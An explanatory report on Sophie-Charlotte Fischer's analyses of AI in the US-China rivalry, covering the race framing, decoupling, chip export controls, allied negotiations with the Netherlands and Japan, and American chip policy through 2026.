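# Sophie-Charlotte Fischer on AI in the rivalry between the United States and China

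## Who Sophie-Charlotte Fischer is and what she has written

Sophie-Charlotte Fischer is a security scholar who studies how states treat technologies they consider important to their power. Much of her work concerns the role of artificial intelligence (AI) in the rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading countries in the field. For about two decades, shared supply chains, cross-border investment and the movement of researchers linked the two countries' technology industries ever more closely. From the end of the 2000s, Washington increasingly saw China as a competitor, and both governments have since loosened many of those ties. Political scientists call this kind of rivalry great-power competition, in which the most powerful states contend for military, economic and political advantage. Fischer writes from Switzerland, a small, neutral exporting country that would prefer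 not to choose between the two.

According to an undated profile by the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, Fischer holds a bachelor's degree in liberal arts and sciences from University College Maastricht and a master's in international security from Sciences Po in Paris. She worked at the Asia-Pacific office of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and at the NATO Defense College, and spent time at the German Foreign Office and the German Institute for Human Rights. She then went to the Center for Security Studies (CSS), a research centre for Swiss and international security policy at ETH Zurich, to do a doctorate.

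The author's note in Fischer's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), a German-language analysis of China's plans for AI, lists the three subjects of her dissertation: the private sector's role in developing new technologies with military uses, models for regulating military AI, and the strategic development of AI in China and the United States. Nearly everything she wrote afterwards deals with the first subject, where companies build the technology and governments with different aims want to direct it.

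During her doctorate, Fischer was also a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group at the University of Oxford that studies how states and firms could manage advanced AI. By September 2022 she was a Senior Researcher in the CSS's Swiss and Euro-Atlantic Security Team. The sources for this report cover her jobs and writing only up to 2023, so they don't include her views on the second Trump administration or on AI systems released since then.

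### The texts

ETH Zurich's catalogue of her publications, *Sophie-Charlotte Fischer*, lists 26 works. They range well beyond AI and include a 2017 journal article with Michael Haas on targeted killing and autonomous weapons, as well as pieces on digital technology in the coronavirus pandemic, French technology policy and China's space programme. Five deal most directly with the US-Chinese rivalry over AI.

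- February 2018: Fischer asks how well placed China is to lead the world in AI by 2030, and whether a new technology race has begun.
- March 2019: Fischer and Wenger (2019) ask whether joint research could keep AI from becoming a mere object of great-power competition. Andreas Wenger edits the CSS's yearbook *Strategic Trends*. A short article version appeared that June as Diplomatic Courier's *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*.
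- March 2021: Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *AI Policy Levers*, ask which tools the US government already has, under existing law, to influence AI research and its use.
- September 2022: Fischer (2022), in *US-China "Tech Decoupling"*, asks what the separation of the two technology industries means for Switzerland.
- May 2023: Fischer (2023), in *Silicon Curtain*, asks whether Washington can get its allies to join in withholding technology from China. The chapter covers events up to mid-March of that year.

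Most of these are short policy analyses for Swiss and European readers. The 2018 and 2022 texts are four pages each and include advice for the Swiss government. The 2023 chapter is longer, with 46 endnotes, and closes with advice to US allies in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Fischer bases her arguments on government strategies, laws, speeches, press reports and other researchers' studies, and does not gather new data or build a model. In the 2023 chapter, she also draws on a detailed case study.

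Her sources therefore matter. In 2018 she took the evidence for an American lead in AI investment, firms and patents from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. In 2022 her figures for what American chip firms stood to lose in China came from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby with an obvious interest in the answer. Her 2023 account of the talks between Washington, The Hague and Tokyo relies heavily on news reports, because the three governments had said very little about what they had agreed. Such sourcing is not unusual for policy analysis, but it makes her texts better evidence of how governments explained their measures than of how well the measures worked.

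The 2021 report has eight authors, is written for researchers in AI governance, and makes no recommendations. Fischer and her colleagues listed policy tools from their earlier research, asked experts for more, and judged how likely the government was to use each one on AI. They did not search systematically, and they call their inferences "necessarily somewhat subjective". These judgments are the whole group's, and the 2019 proposal is likewise as much Wenger's as Fischer's.

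In early 2018, when the recent milestone in AI was a program that played the board game Go, Fischer wrote that every existing application was "narrow", meaning that it could do one particular task, such as translation. Large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, appear in neither her 2022 text nor her 2023 chapter. Both treat AI as one of several advanced fields that a state may want to hold, alongside quantum technology and the chip industry, which underlies the other two.

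### The basic terms

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and AI is a very broad example. A Chinese ministry's plan of December 2017, which Fischer described a few weeks later, set product goals for connected vehicles, service robots, face recognition and medical diagnosis. The military uses she listed were combining and analysing data, helping commanders to decide, and building more autonomous weapons. Civilian and military uses rely on much the same methods and hardware, so a government that wants to keep AI from a rival's army ends up regulating ordinary trade, most of it between companies with no connection to any army.

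The line between civilian and military technology is even harder to draw in China, because the government deliberately combines the two. Military-civil fusion, a national strategy since 2013, brings together the armed forces, private companies and universities to modernise the military and raise economic growth. Fischer thought in 2018 that this could give China an important advantage over the United States, where the business of private firms is less closely tied to the government's strategic interests. The strategy also gave Washington a reason to stop selling to China. Fischer wrote in 2023 that it particularly worried US policymakers, because any sale to a Chinese company might also be a sale to the Chinese military.

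The main instrument for stopping transfers of technology is the export control, a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence for it. The rule can apply to an item, such as a type of processor, or to a recipient. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of companies and people, and suppliers need a licence to send them some or all controlled items. The best-known Chinese company on the list is Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment. Controls also cover know-how, and Fischer and colleagues pointed out that wider controls on AI could shut foreign students out of some university research projects.

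How much technology to control is a political choice. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a "high fence around a small yard", which meant cutting China off from advanced technology with military relevance while leaving other trade alone. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls during the Cold War and today, described early signs that the second Trump administration would keep the controls and add to them.

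Export controls are one part of a wider process, decoupling. Stanford FSI's *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, which Fischer recommends to her readers, uses the word for the growing separation of two technology "ecosystems" that had been unusually dependent on each other. Fischer is more specific about what separates. She names four flows across the border:

- Technology: the United States restricts sales of advanced processors to China.
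- Capital: it screens Chinese investment in American technology firms, and China restricts foreign investment in sectors such as cloud services.
- Talent: US authorities look harder at the work of Chinese scientists in the country.
- Data: Washington has moved to limit Chinese access to American data.

She calls the decoupling partial and gradual. What she describes is less like the clean break the word suggests than a set of separate measures, which the two governments adopted at different times and for different reasons. Some of the American measures began as attempts to bring back jobs or respond to human rights abuses.

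### Why chips matter so much

Modern AI systems learn from examples. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of data and adjusts the system little by little until it picks up the patterns. This takes a vast number of calculations, which specialised chips can do fast enough to be practical. Stanford HAI (2024), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, states that nobody can build a system like ChatGPT without chips and the energy to run them. Chips can also be counted, and the brief gives figures for three universities. Harvard announced in 2023 that it had bought 384 of Nvidia's H100 processors, the best available at the time, and in 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced a purchase of 600 and Princeton one of 300.

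The other ingredients of AI are much harder to hold back than chips, which are physical objects that someone has to manufacture and ship. Fischer observed in 2018 that AI is difficult for a state to control because researchers publish an exceptional share of their results openly, skilled people and money move across borders, and AI itself is intangible. She also noted that China had not managed to develop especially powerful AI chips, as its own planners admitted. She did not predict the later American policy in that text, but together these observations make it look almost predictable.

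The pressure grows with time because, by the rule of thumb known as Moore's Law, the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) that fit on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, a six-year-old chip has about an eighth as many transistors as a new one. A country with older chips can make up some of the difference by using more chips and more electricity, but this costs more. Fischer adds that the doubling has slowed in recent years, which should make each year of lag somewhat less harmful.

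Few firms can make the most advanced chips, and fewer still can make the machines needed to produce them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. A step that so few firms can perform is a chokepoint, because whoever controls those firms can cut others off. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The final target was China's military AI, according to *Allied Perspectives on Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), an event notice from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fischer's account of the aims is slightly broader and includes technology that could enable human rights violations.

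### The argument in four steps

Fischer's five texts, read in order, form a fairly continuous argument, though she never sets out her position as a single theory. The 2022 text comes closest to covering the whole argument.

1. States come to see AI as a strategic resource. Fischer and Wenger's 2019 article gives the reason: governments expect AI to have far-reaching effects on the economy, society and the military. Once they expect that, they no longer want to leave its development to the market.
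2. They restrict and subsidise. Each government tries to keep its own technology from the other and pays to build up what it lacks at home. National security joins efficiency as a guiding principle, and in places replaces it.
3. Third countries come under pressure to choose. Supply chains run through many states, so neither power can separate from the other without disturbing everyone else. Fischer expected in 2023 that the pressure would grow most on technologically capable allies of the United States in Europe and East Asia, whose cooperation Washington needs.
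4. Neutral institutions could keep some cooperation alive. In 2019 this meant an international research hub in Switzerland. By 2022 it meant Switzerland as a "tech intermediary", a neutral state that starts and hosts technology projects with both American and Chinese participants.

The first three steps describe how governments behave, so readers can check them against what governments have done since. The fourth is a proposal, and it is hard to reconcile with the third. If the pressure to choose a side is as strong as Fischer thinks, a neutral host will find it increasingly difficult to operate, and its American and Chinese guests will have more reason to stay away. She seems to have seen this difficulty, since in 2022 she urged the Swiss government to act "before the window of opportunity closes". The case for a neutral host therefore depends on how quickly the first three steps unfold.

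## Is there an AI race between the United States and China?

In February 2018, Fischer was hesitant to say that a race had begun. She put the phrase in a heading with a question mark, and the German and English editions of the analysis differ on the answer. The German summary reports the assessment that a new technology race already exists. In the English edition, Fischer (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that China's ambitions are "likely to set off" one. By June 2019, she and Wenger wrote without qualification that a race had started.

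### China's plan and the missing American one

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the professional player Lee Sedol at the board game Go, years before experts had thought it possible. Fischer writes that, in hindsight, this was the wake-up call that led China's leaders to make AI a national priority. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a development plan for AI. Fischer found its targets ambitious and its methods vague. She thought its main purpose was to show that the Communist Party's top leaders cared about AI, which would speed up an industrial development already under way.

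Fischer sums up the three steps of China's AI plan as catching up with the United States by 2020, overtaking it by 2025 and leading the world by 2030. The plan itself is milder, since its three goals don't mention a rival country and the 2025 goal covers only some technologies, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) by a group of China specialists.

| Year | Fischer's summary | Goal in the plan | Target for the core AI industry |
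|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Catch up with the US | Be in step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Overtake the US | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China as the primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan |

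China's best models have not passed those of the United States, so it missed the 2025 goal as Fischer words it. It can plausibly claim to have met the goal as the plan words it, which was to lead in some fields. Fischer's account of a rivalry does have a basis in the plan, which calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims for a first-mover advantage.

Besides military-civil fusion, Fischer saw several advantages for China. Its researchers could build on results that foreign companies and universities published openly. China had more internet and smartphone users than any other country and weak data protection, so its firms had enormous datasets for training. Loose regulation and fewer ethical scruples let them deploy products quickly, which in her view turned Chinese society into a giant test laboratory. Millions of surveillance cameras already used face recognition.

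But Fischer also saw two Chinese weaknesses, chips and talent. The Chinese government acknowledged both in its plan, which, in DigiChina's translation, describes the supply of top AI specialists as far short of demand. The government was already trying to fix the chip problem. In October 2017 the science ministry invited bids for 13 "transformative" projects, including an AI chip meant to outperform a particular Nvidia product.

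Fischer wrote that China's armed forces had no official AI strategy, but that their leaders saw an urgent need to adopt the technology and were funding several research projects. The German edition gives the expected uses as data analysis, support for commanders and more autonomous weapons. The English edition adds swarm intelligence, which lets many simple machines act together. Fischer wrote in the German edition that AI offered China a chance to move ahead of the United States in military technology, but in the English edition she wrote only that China could keep the United States from gaining an uncontested edge. She names no system in service in either edition, so we can't tell from them how far the Chinese military had got.

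The American military's Third Offset Strategy of 2014, a plan to preserve its technological advantage, identified AI as a key technology. But the Pentagon avoided risk, bought technology slowly and could not attract the best AI specialists. Fischer thought it inconceivable that the US government would merge private and state resources as China's does, so she pointed to smaller schemes for acquiring commercial technology, such as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental.

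Fischer most sharply criticized the first Trump administration, arguing that it had mostly reacted to China by obstructing Chinese investment in American AI instead of building on the American lead. It shelved the Obama administration's 2016 research plan for AI, which resembled China's. The White House science office had shrunk to a third of its former staff (a quarter, in the German edition), and a restrictive immigration policy made it harder to hire talent. That left technology companies to decide the direction of American AI.

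Two German political scientists, Diehl and Lambach (2022), later reached much the same verdict on those years in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, describing a shelved plan, less money for AI research and no clear strategy. In their reconstruction, the two governments also learned from and reacted to each other, and the pace picked up around 2017, so Fischer's story about AlphaGo probably describes one trigger among several. The American plans of 2014 and 2016 came before the Chinese one, which then struck some Americans as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

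### What a race does to AI

The 2018 analysis is about who is ahead. In the 2019 article in Diplomatic Courier, Fischer and Wenger ask how the contest affects the technology and the rest of the world. Their first worry is that research could become less transparent, because governments that regard AI as a strategic resource try to steer innovation and control who gets the results.

Their second worry is haste, because political competition makes the risks of using immature systems worse. Machine learning systems still failed in ways their designers had not foreseen, and companies already faced a conflict between releasing a product quickly and making it safe. The third worry is that a few large companies, mainly American and Chinese, held most of the resources, which left public research institutes and smaller firms less able to compete. Countries without such companies could come to depend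 on foreign oligopolies for the technology and on foreign governments for access to it.

The article argues in general terms and gives no case in which rivalry between states led a company to release an unsafe system. Commercial competition alone could produce the same haste. The claim about haste is plausible, but the article doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from the US-Chinese contest.

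It is also slightly at odds with the 2018 text, which counts open publication among China's advantages. An American official could read that as a reason to publish less, the reaction that Fischer and Wenger regret a year later.

Neither text recommends racing. The earlier one comes closest when Fischer faults Washington for failing to extend its lead, but she addresses her advice there to Swiss politicians, urging them to start a debate on safe and ethical AI and to examine how training foreign specialists might affect other countries' military resources. The 2019 article proposes an international research hub, which would fit poorly with an aim of winning a race.

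### The case for winning

Other writers accept the description and draw the opposite conclusion. The fullest argument is *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), which Bill Drexel wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It starts from four areas that AI could transform: the norms of warfare, the power of states over citizens, genetic engineering and catastrophic accidents. All four need rules that the two powers agree on, but Drexel rates the potential for cooperation as low in warfare and genetics, negligible on state power and medium-low on catastrophic risks. If the two were nearly equal and China would not cooperate, each would have reason to lower its standards to keep up. A large American lead would avoid this, because the United States could then shape the norms largely by itself.

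The report acknowledges that safety advocates fear the haste of a race, but responds that the race is already under way and that no better alternative is feasible. It argues that China's weak safety culture is the most likely source of catastrophic risk, so spreading American AI may do more for safety than negotiating with Beijing.

The argument is coherent, but it depends heavily on the premise that China won't cooperate. It also requires a lead big enough to matter. If near-equality is dangerous, then a gap of a few months between the two countries' best models is already dangerous, and the report's remedy would have to work very fast.

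*Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) gives more evidence that China is serious about competing. Williams, then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, quotes a June 2024 speech in which Xi Jinping told scientists that they were on the "main battlefield of international competition". Local governments provided two-thirds of China's public science and technology funding in 2022, and the city of Hefei runs twelve state-backed venture funds. Even Moutai, a state-owned liquor maker, has set up funds to invest in chips and biotechnology. Williams concludes that China is a peer competitor and that the United States must "run faster", adopting AI widely and avoiding rules based on exaggerated views of its risks. The evidence for Chinese ambition is strong, but it gives weaker support to the advice on regulation, because the risks of AI don't shrink when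 a rival is determined to develop it.

### The case against the word

Much of the criticism of the race framing targets the narrower term "arms race". Diehl and Lambach define an arms race as a contest in which states push each other to seek superiority in military equipment at an increasing pace. They argue that AI doesn't fit this definition because military spending on it was far below the level of an arms race, private companies led the research, and AI is at most a component of a weapon. They make a partial exception for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, because an arms race in these weapons is possible.

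None of this contradicts Fischer, who wrote of a technology race. Diehl and Lambach accept that a race for technological leadership exists. They made a second exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. They thought AGI could upset the nuclear balance and set off a global arms race, but in 2022 they considered it a distant prospect, if it was possible at all. American and Chinese labs now pursue AGI openly, so by the essay's own reasoning the term "arms race" has become less far-fetched.

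In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead of "arms race". They examined 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union and found that governments swing between seeing a rival's gain in AI as their own loss and believing that everybody can gain. The governments pursue prosperity and status as well as security, and they rely on cross-border networks of companies and universities. The researchers worry that military language hides this cooperation and makes speed look more important than safety. The government papers they cite date from 2017 to 2021, before Washington's broad chip controls of October 2022, so a similar study of newer papers might find less talk of shared gains.

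The sharpest criticism of the AI race story is that it serves technology firms and defence contractors, partly by making regulation look like a gift to China. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review by He and Heeks of policy documents and 62 academic publications, found this charge repeatedly. Diehl and Lambach say that CNAS helped to popularise the term “arms race” in Washington and has close ties to the American arms industry. That is a reason to check its arguments carefully, though it doesn't refute them.

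Some writers whose work He and Heeks reviewed also accuse Americans of exaggerating China's abilities, as Americans once exaggerated Soviet bombers and missiles. One study that He and Heeks cite counted 61 notable American AI models and 15 Chinese ones. The argument is weaker now than when they reviewed it. A count of models is a poor measure of the gap between the best ones, and that gap has since become small.

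### What the disagreement turns on

Hardly anyone in this debate can say where the race's finish line is. Air University (2021), a US Air Force institution, called the contest a race "without end (hopefully)". Williams expects it to last decades and compares AI to electricity, a technology in which no country ever won a race. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, says Washington agrees that it must compete but has not agreed on the outcome it wants.

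AGI is the best candidate for a finish line. A three-month lead might be decisive if the first country to build AGI could use it to stay ahead permanently, but there would be little to win if the other country could copy the result within those three months. Nobody has settled which is more likely, and this question underlies much of the disagreement over how hard to compete.

It is also unclear whether both states are running the same race. Kahl counts five:

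- building the most advanced models
- putting AI to use across the economy
- supplying other countries with it
- adopting it in government and the military
- a race to the bottom on safety, which both should avoid

Kahl thinks the United States has a meaningful lead in the first, but that China is much closer, or ahead, in almost all the others. In What Comes Next's *Colin Kahl on The Myth of the AI Race*, he expects a world with two AI powers that are strong in different areas. China's 2017 plan partly supports his view, since it has long passages on factories, farms, hospitals and courts. But the plan also includes the goal of occupying the "commanding heights" of AI technology, so the two countries' goals overlap where the rivalry is fiercest.

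It is harder to show that the word "race" itself changes policy. A Brookings discussion from June 2026 opens with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China trails substantially and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that America "cannot lose" the AI arms race. The moderator observes that the Trump administration often uses this framing to explain its drive for more energy production and fewer limits on AI companies. As the critics predicted, the word is useful for justifying policy, but an administration that dislikes regulation might have pursued the same policies without it. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Graylin calls the underlying argument, that America must race because China won't slow down, "complete BS".

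### The 2018 judgements in 2026

Fischer wrote that the United States led and that China was closing the gap. Both are still true, and the gap is now easier to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of each open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

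The lag between leading Chinese models and their American counterparts depends on when it is measured, because it grows daily until the next strong open model appears. It was only 64 days when the developers released Kimi's weights in early November. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, so the lag at release has been shrinking.

Other measurements give somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. An undated comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. The larger figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All of these measurements compare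 open models with closed ones, which only roughly approximates comparing Chinese models with American ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have had better models in private before they released them.

Chips remain China's weak point, as Fischer said. In November 2025 Kahl estimated that about 75 per cent of the world's high-end computing power for AI was in the United States or controlled by American cloud companies, and about 15 per cent was in China. The best Chinese-made chips were 60 to 70 per cent as good as those Nvidia made in 2022. Kahl thought China was probably years behind in chips and months behind in models. The Chinese government is pursuing self-reliance at every level, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Chinese models may stay so close with so much less computing power partly because repeating a known result takes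 less computing power than reaching it first, which would fit Fischer's point about open research.

In 2018 China benefited from what others published openly, and Fischer didn't foresee how that would change. MERICS reports that many Chinese companies now release their own models in the hope of attracting researchers and developers worldwide, while most leading American labs keep theirs closed. The pressure toward isolationism that worried Fischer and Wenger is real, but commercial motives can work against it.

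Fischer's judgement that Chinese companies face light regulation has aged worst. China has had a personal data law since 2021 and rules for generative AI services since 2023. The 2017 plan had already promised the first AI laws and a system for assessing safety by 2025, and *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes China's ambition to be the driving force in defining ethical norms for AI. None of this protects citizens much from the state. MERICS finds genuine concern about AI ethics alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. Fischer was right about surveillance, but Chinese companies can no longer count on light rules, and the US government now talks of removing regulation.

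The United States also now has the strategy that Fischer found missing. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan whose title refers to winning the race. Williams describes a broader policy of government support for industry, export controls and limits on American investment in China. In 2018 Fischer criticised Washington for blocking China instead of building up American strengths. Washington now does both, and its restrictions go far beyond the investment screening she was writing about.

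## Technology restrictions, their costs and the need for allies

Political scientists use the term technology nationalism for policies that keep technology from a rival while building up a country's own industry. Fischer's 2022 and 2023 texts describe such policies without using the term. In the earlier article *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) use a similar term when they warn that competition over AI could help push the world back towards "techno-nationalist economic blocs".

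Fischer wrote in 2022 that American policy had continued from President Trump to President Biden. The first Trump administration screened Chinese investment and blacklisted Huawei, but it also spent more on AI and quantum research, which softens her 2018 complaint that it relied only on obstruction. Biden used milder language but added more Chinese companies to the Entity List and restricted sales of high-end Nvidia and AMD processors. In August 2022 he signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provides $52.7 billion for chip research, manufacturing and training.

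Beijing began trying to rely less on Western technology earlier than many in the American debate assumed. Fischer traces the effort back to a science plan of 2006, followed by the industrial plan Made in China 2025. A later strategy, "dual circulation", aims to strengthen key industries at home and then use their competitiveness abroad. The government has also promoted open-source hardware such as RISC-V, a free standard for the basic commands that a processor carries out. A Chinese firm that designs chips around RISC-V doesn't need a foreign company's proprietary design, which Washington could cut off.

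### The American toolbox

In the 2021 report on policy levers, Fischer and colleagues ranked ten tools by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for national security reasons.

| Tool | What it does | Judgement in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | Pays for projects and grants | In use, further use likely |
| Foreign investment restrictions | Limit foreign stakes in US firms | In use, further use likely |
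| Export controls | Limit sales and transfers abroad | In use, further use likely |
| Visa vetting | Keeps out some students and workers | In limited use, further use plausible |
| Wider visa pathways | Admit more skilled workers | Major reform unlikely |
| Secrecy orders | Block disclosure of patent applications | Perhaps in isolated use |
| Prepublication screening | Invites researchers to submit drafts for review | Unlikely unless security fears rise sharply |
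| Defense Production Act | Makes firms supply goods for national defence | Unlikely unless security fears rise sharply |
| Antitrust enforcement | Restrains powerful firms, or spares them | Unlikely for security reasons |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Classifies a whole field from the start, as with nuclear weapons | Very unlikely |

The tools ranked near the top mostly act on money, goods and people. Tools that would suppress research rank lower, because AI researchers publish quickly and private companies do most of the leading work. In early 2021, the United States had only minimal controls on graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and much stricter ones on a type that buyers can rewire for their own purposes. Nineteen months later, graphics processors were central to American policy.

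The 2019 article helps to explain why the controls ended up on hardware. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe argue that an export control works when the country imposing it dominates the market, alone or with willing allies, and when the item is hard to move unnoticed. Algorithms meet neither condition. They make an exception for the equipment and expertise needed to design and make AI chips, where a few democracies still had an edge. They identified this Chinese weakness before Washington targeted it, but they called export controls a niche tool and did not recommend using them this way.

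### Three costs of separation

The first drawback Fischer identifies comes from specialisation in the chip industry. Some steps depend on skills that only a handful of companies and experts have, and a government can't duplicate those skills just by spending money.

The second is the economic cost. Trump's tariffs had already raised the price of Chinese goods for American consumers, at a time when inflation was at a 40-year high. Fischer cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that losing access to the Chinese market could reduce the chip industry's output by up to 124 billion dollars and its research spending by 12 billion, and eliminate more than 100,000 American jobs. These are upper limits for a complete loss of access. Fischer describes a partial decoupling, so the figures are estimates of what was at risk, not of the policy's actual effects.

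The third drawback is lost innovation. Technology companies spend part of their revenue on research, and both countries benefit from researchers who move between them. If decoupling reduces this spending or movement, it weakens the competitiveness it was meant to protect.

Leung, Fischer and Dafoe had offered a historical example. A 1999 law put communications satellites on the US munitions list, and the American share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. Because the law came only in the last year of this decline, it can explain little of it. The claim that export restrictions reduce market share is plausible, but this example is weak evidence for it.

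### From staying ahead to freezing China's progress

Fischer's 2023 chapter, *Silicon Curtain*, starts from a change in US aims. Earlier administrations had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan announced that the United States would now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Fischer takes this to mean freezing China's progress in those fields. Sullivan's words don't quite require that, since a country can also extend its lead by advancing faster. But the controls that the United States imposed the following month support her reading, because they also covered the know-how and parts China could use to develop its own chipmaking machines.

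The new aim of a freeze is much more demanding than staying two generations ahead, because it fails as soon as one capable supplier is willing to sell. Staying ahead is possible even with some leaks.

Fischer compares today's technology restrictions with those of the Cold War. In 1949 and 1950, Washington persuaded its NATO allies to join the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which agreed on what its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Conditions then favoured such controls. Production crossed fewer borders than today, and by one estimate American companies and agencies were the source of about 70 per cent of the world's cutting-edge technology in the 1970s. The US government also paid for a much larger share of research. Its allies depended on American aid and shared its view of the enemy.

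Despite CoCom's controls, the Soviets obtained Western computers, semiconductors and lasers. West Germany and Britain pressed for more trade with the East, and companies resented the rules. The nearest precedent for today's policy, a separate committee with stricter rules for China, did worse. The allies set it up in 1952 and had disbanded it by 1957 because they could not agree on how strict to be.

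No body comparable to CoCom exists now. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, decides by consensus, includes Russia and can't enforce anything. Taiwan and Singapore are not members. The United States proposed a chip alliance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but they hesitated because they feared Chinese retaliation.

Washington can't restrict China's access to chip technology effectively on its own because the chokepoints lie in several countries. American firms dominate chip design software, and Taiwan's TSMC leads in manufacturing. A chip factory needs more than 50 types of equipment, and the most advanced come from a few American, Japanese and Dutch companies. If the American companies alone stop selling to China, Chinese factories can keep buying from the others. Japanese and Dutch firms might also develop the products that their American competitors can no longer sell in China,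 and the Americans would have less revenue to spend on research.

The United States can extend its technology restrictions without allied consent through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers goods that foreigners make with US-controlled equipment or software. The Trump administration used the rule to cut Huawei off from chips. Fischer worries that allies who feel coerced will remove American parts from their products, after which the rule would no longer apply to them.

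### The Dutch and Japanese case

Fischer tests her argument on the negotiations that followed the October 2022 controls. ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, were already off limits to China after pressure from the Trump administration. Washington now wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the next most advanced class, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and other equipment. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned American firms that this could take up to nine months.

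The Dutch and Japanese governments did not see China quite as Washington did. For the Dutch, as for most Europeans, Russia was the greater threat. Japan had more reason to fear China, with which it disputes the Senkaku islands, but China was also its largest trading partner. Tokyo Electron reportedly earned about a quarter of its revenue there. Both governments also disliked being told what to do. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said the Netherlands would "not copy the American measures one-to-one".

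Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the tension over Taiwan, however, had reminded both countries how much they depended on American protection. Fischer thinks this dependence gave Washington considerable leverage, but says it was unclear whether Washington had used it.

In January 2023 the press reported that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had reached an agreement in principle. The three governments gave few details and avoided naming China as the target. When Fischer finished the chapter in March, it was still unclear which machines the deal covered and whether Dutch and Japanese citizens could keep working for Chinese chipmakers. She expected both countries to adopt milder rules than the American ones.

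Japan's licensing rules for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment took effect that July, and Dutch rules for the more advanced DUV machines followed in September. This was a better outcome for Washington than the chapter's heading for this part, "Reluctant Allies", might suggest. But the allies had agreed on their own terms, and the remaining gap is now the subject of a much angrier dispute.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover immersion DUV machines and the servicing of equipment already in China. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. By June 2026, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington over the bill twice in a short period, as NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported. In November the Dutch government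 called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress. It argued, much as Fischer does, that Washington risks undermining the advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

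### American chip policy since 2025

While Congress was trying to tighten the rules on machines, the second Trump administration kept changing its mind about chips.

- **January 2025:** In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
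- **April to July 2025:** The administration halted AI chip exports to China and three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a processor built to fit within the American limits, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- **August 2025:** Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.
- **December 2025:** Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. A rule of January 2026 put such licences on a case-by-case footing, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) recounts.
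- **November 2026:** A new rule restricted remote access to chips outside China.

The revenue deals are hard to reconcile with the official purpose of export controls. A payment doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, and if the chip was harmless, there was little reason to restrict it. A better defence of the deals is that selling China second-best chips keeps its companies dependent on American suppliers. That argument has merit, but it fits a policy of staying a few generations ahead, which Sullivan had abandoned.

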